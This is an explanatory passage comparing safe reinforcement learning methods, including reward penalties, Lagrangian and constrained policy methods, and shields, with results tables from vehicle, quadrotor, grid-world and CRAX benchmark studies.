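Direct comparisons show that a high penalty can be very effective. Yun and colleagues tested low and high penalties alongside their own method and several others on the lane-keeping vehicle and the looping quadrotor. The paths the machines had to follow went outside the safe area by design. Each method had ten training runs and 10,000 test runs per task.

| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error |
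|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO (cost limit) | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL (safety filter) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The agent trained with the high penalty was safer than both constrained methods, and it followed the path more closely than the safety filter in both tasks. It still broke the height limit in about ten of the 10,000 quadrotor runs, by at most 4 millimetres. Yun and colleagues' method halved the errors without any violations, but it requires a known model of the machine, unlike training with the penalty, which uses only experience.

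Simple penalties do less well on a broader benchmark. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A method counted as safe if its average cost per run was below 25, so individual runs could still exceed that limit.

| Method | Settings where it was safe | Settings where it was safe and earned the most |
|---|---|---|
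| PPO, ignoring costs | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with costs subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS (limits each policy update) | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O (raises the penalty after violations) | 71% | 8 of 24 |

Subtracting costs from the reward was safe in 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method overall but tended to get low reward. P3O most often combined safety with the highest reward. It also uses a penalty, but its penalty increases when the agent exceeds the cost limit.

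Training an agent to avoid hazards sometimes reduced its performance only slightly. In one navigation run, an agent trained with a cost limit reached 31 goals while avoiding most of the hazards, compared with 33 goals for an agent that ignored costs.

These rankings are sensitive to tuning and to chance differences between training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering a general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above FOCOPS. The 95% confidence interval for a method's score was typically about ±40% of the score with three training runs and ±22% with five, so small studies can easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

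Shields do well in smaller comparisons. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shielded agent stayed safe throughout training and earned nearly the maximum reward in four grid worlds. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent when the direct route was dangerous. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to respect the safety limit, but each missed the best reward in at least one task.

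*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that its method had the highest average reward in seven of ten cases among methods designed to enforce safety with certainty. Its shield still allowed some violations early in training, when its uncertainty estimates were poor. The method also started with a backup controller and a known safe region, which the methods based on cost limits lacked.

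In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared three ways to enforce safety on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. The system could replace an unsafe action with any safe one, change it to the nearest safe one, or offer the agent only safe actions. All three were safe in every test, and replacement performed best on average across five training algorithms.

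Penalising the agent whenever the shield intervened improved performance further, so a designer can teach the agent with a penalty and enforce the limit with a shield. The shield guarantees safety only if its model covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers who lack such a model have to use methods without hard guarantees, including penalties.
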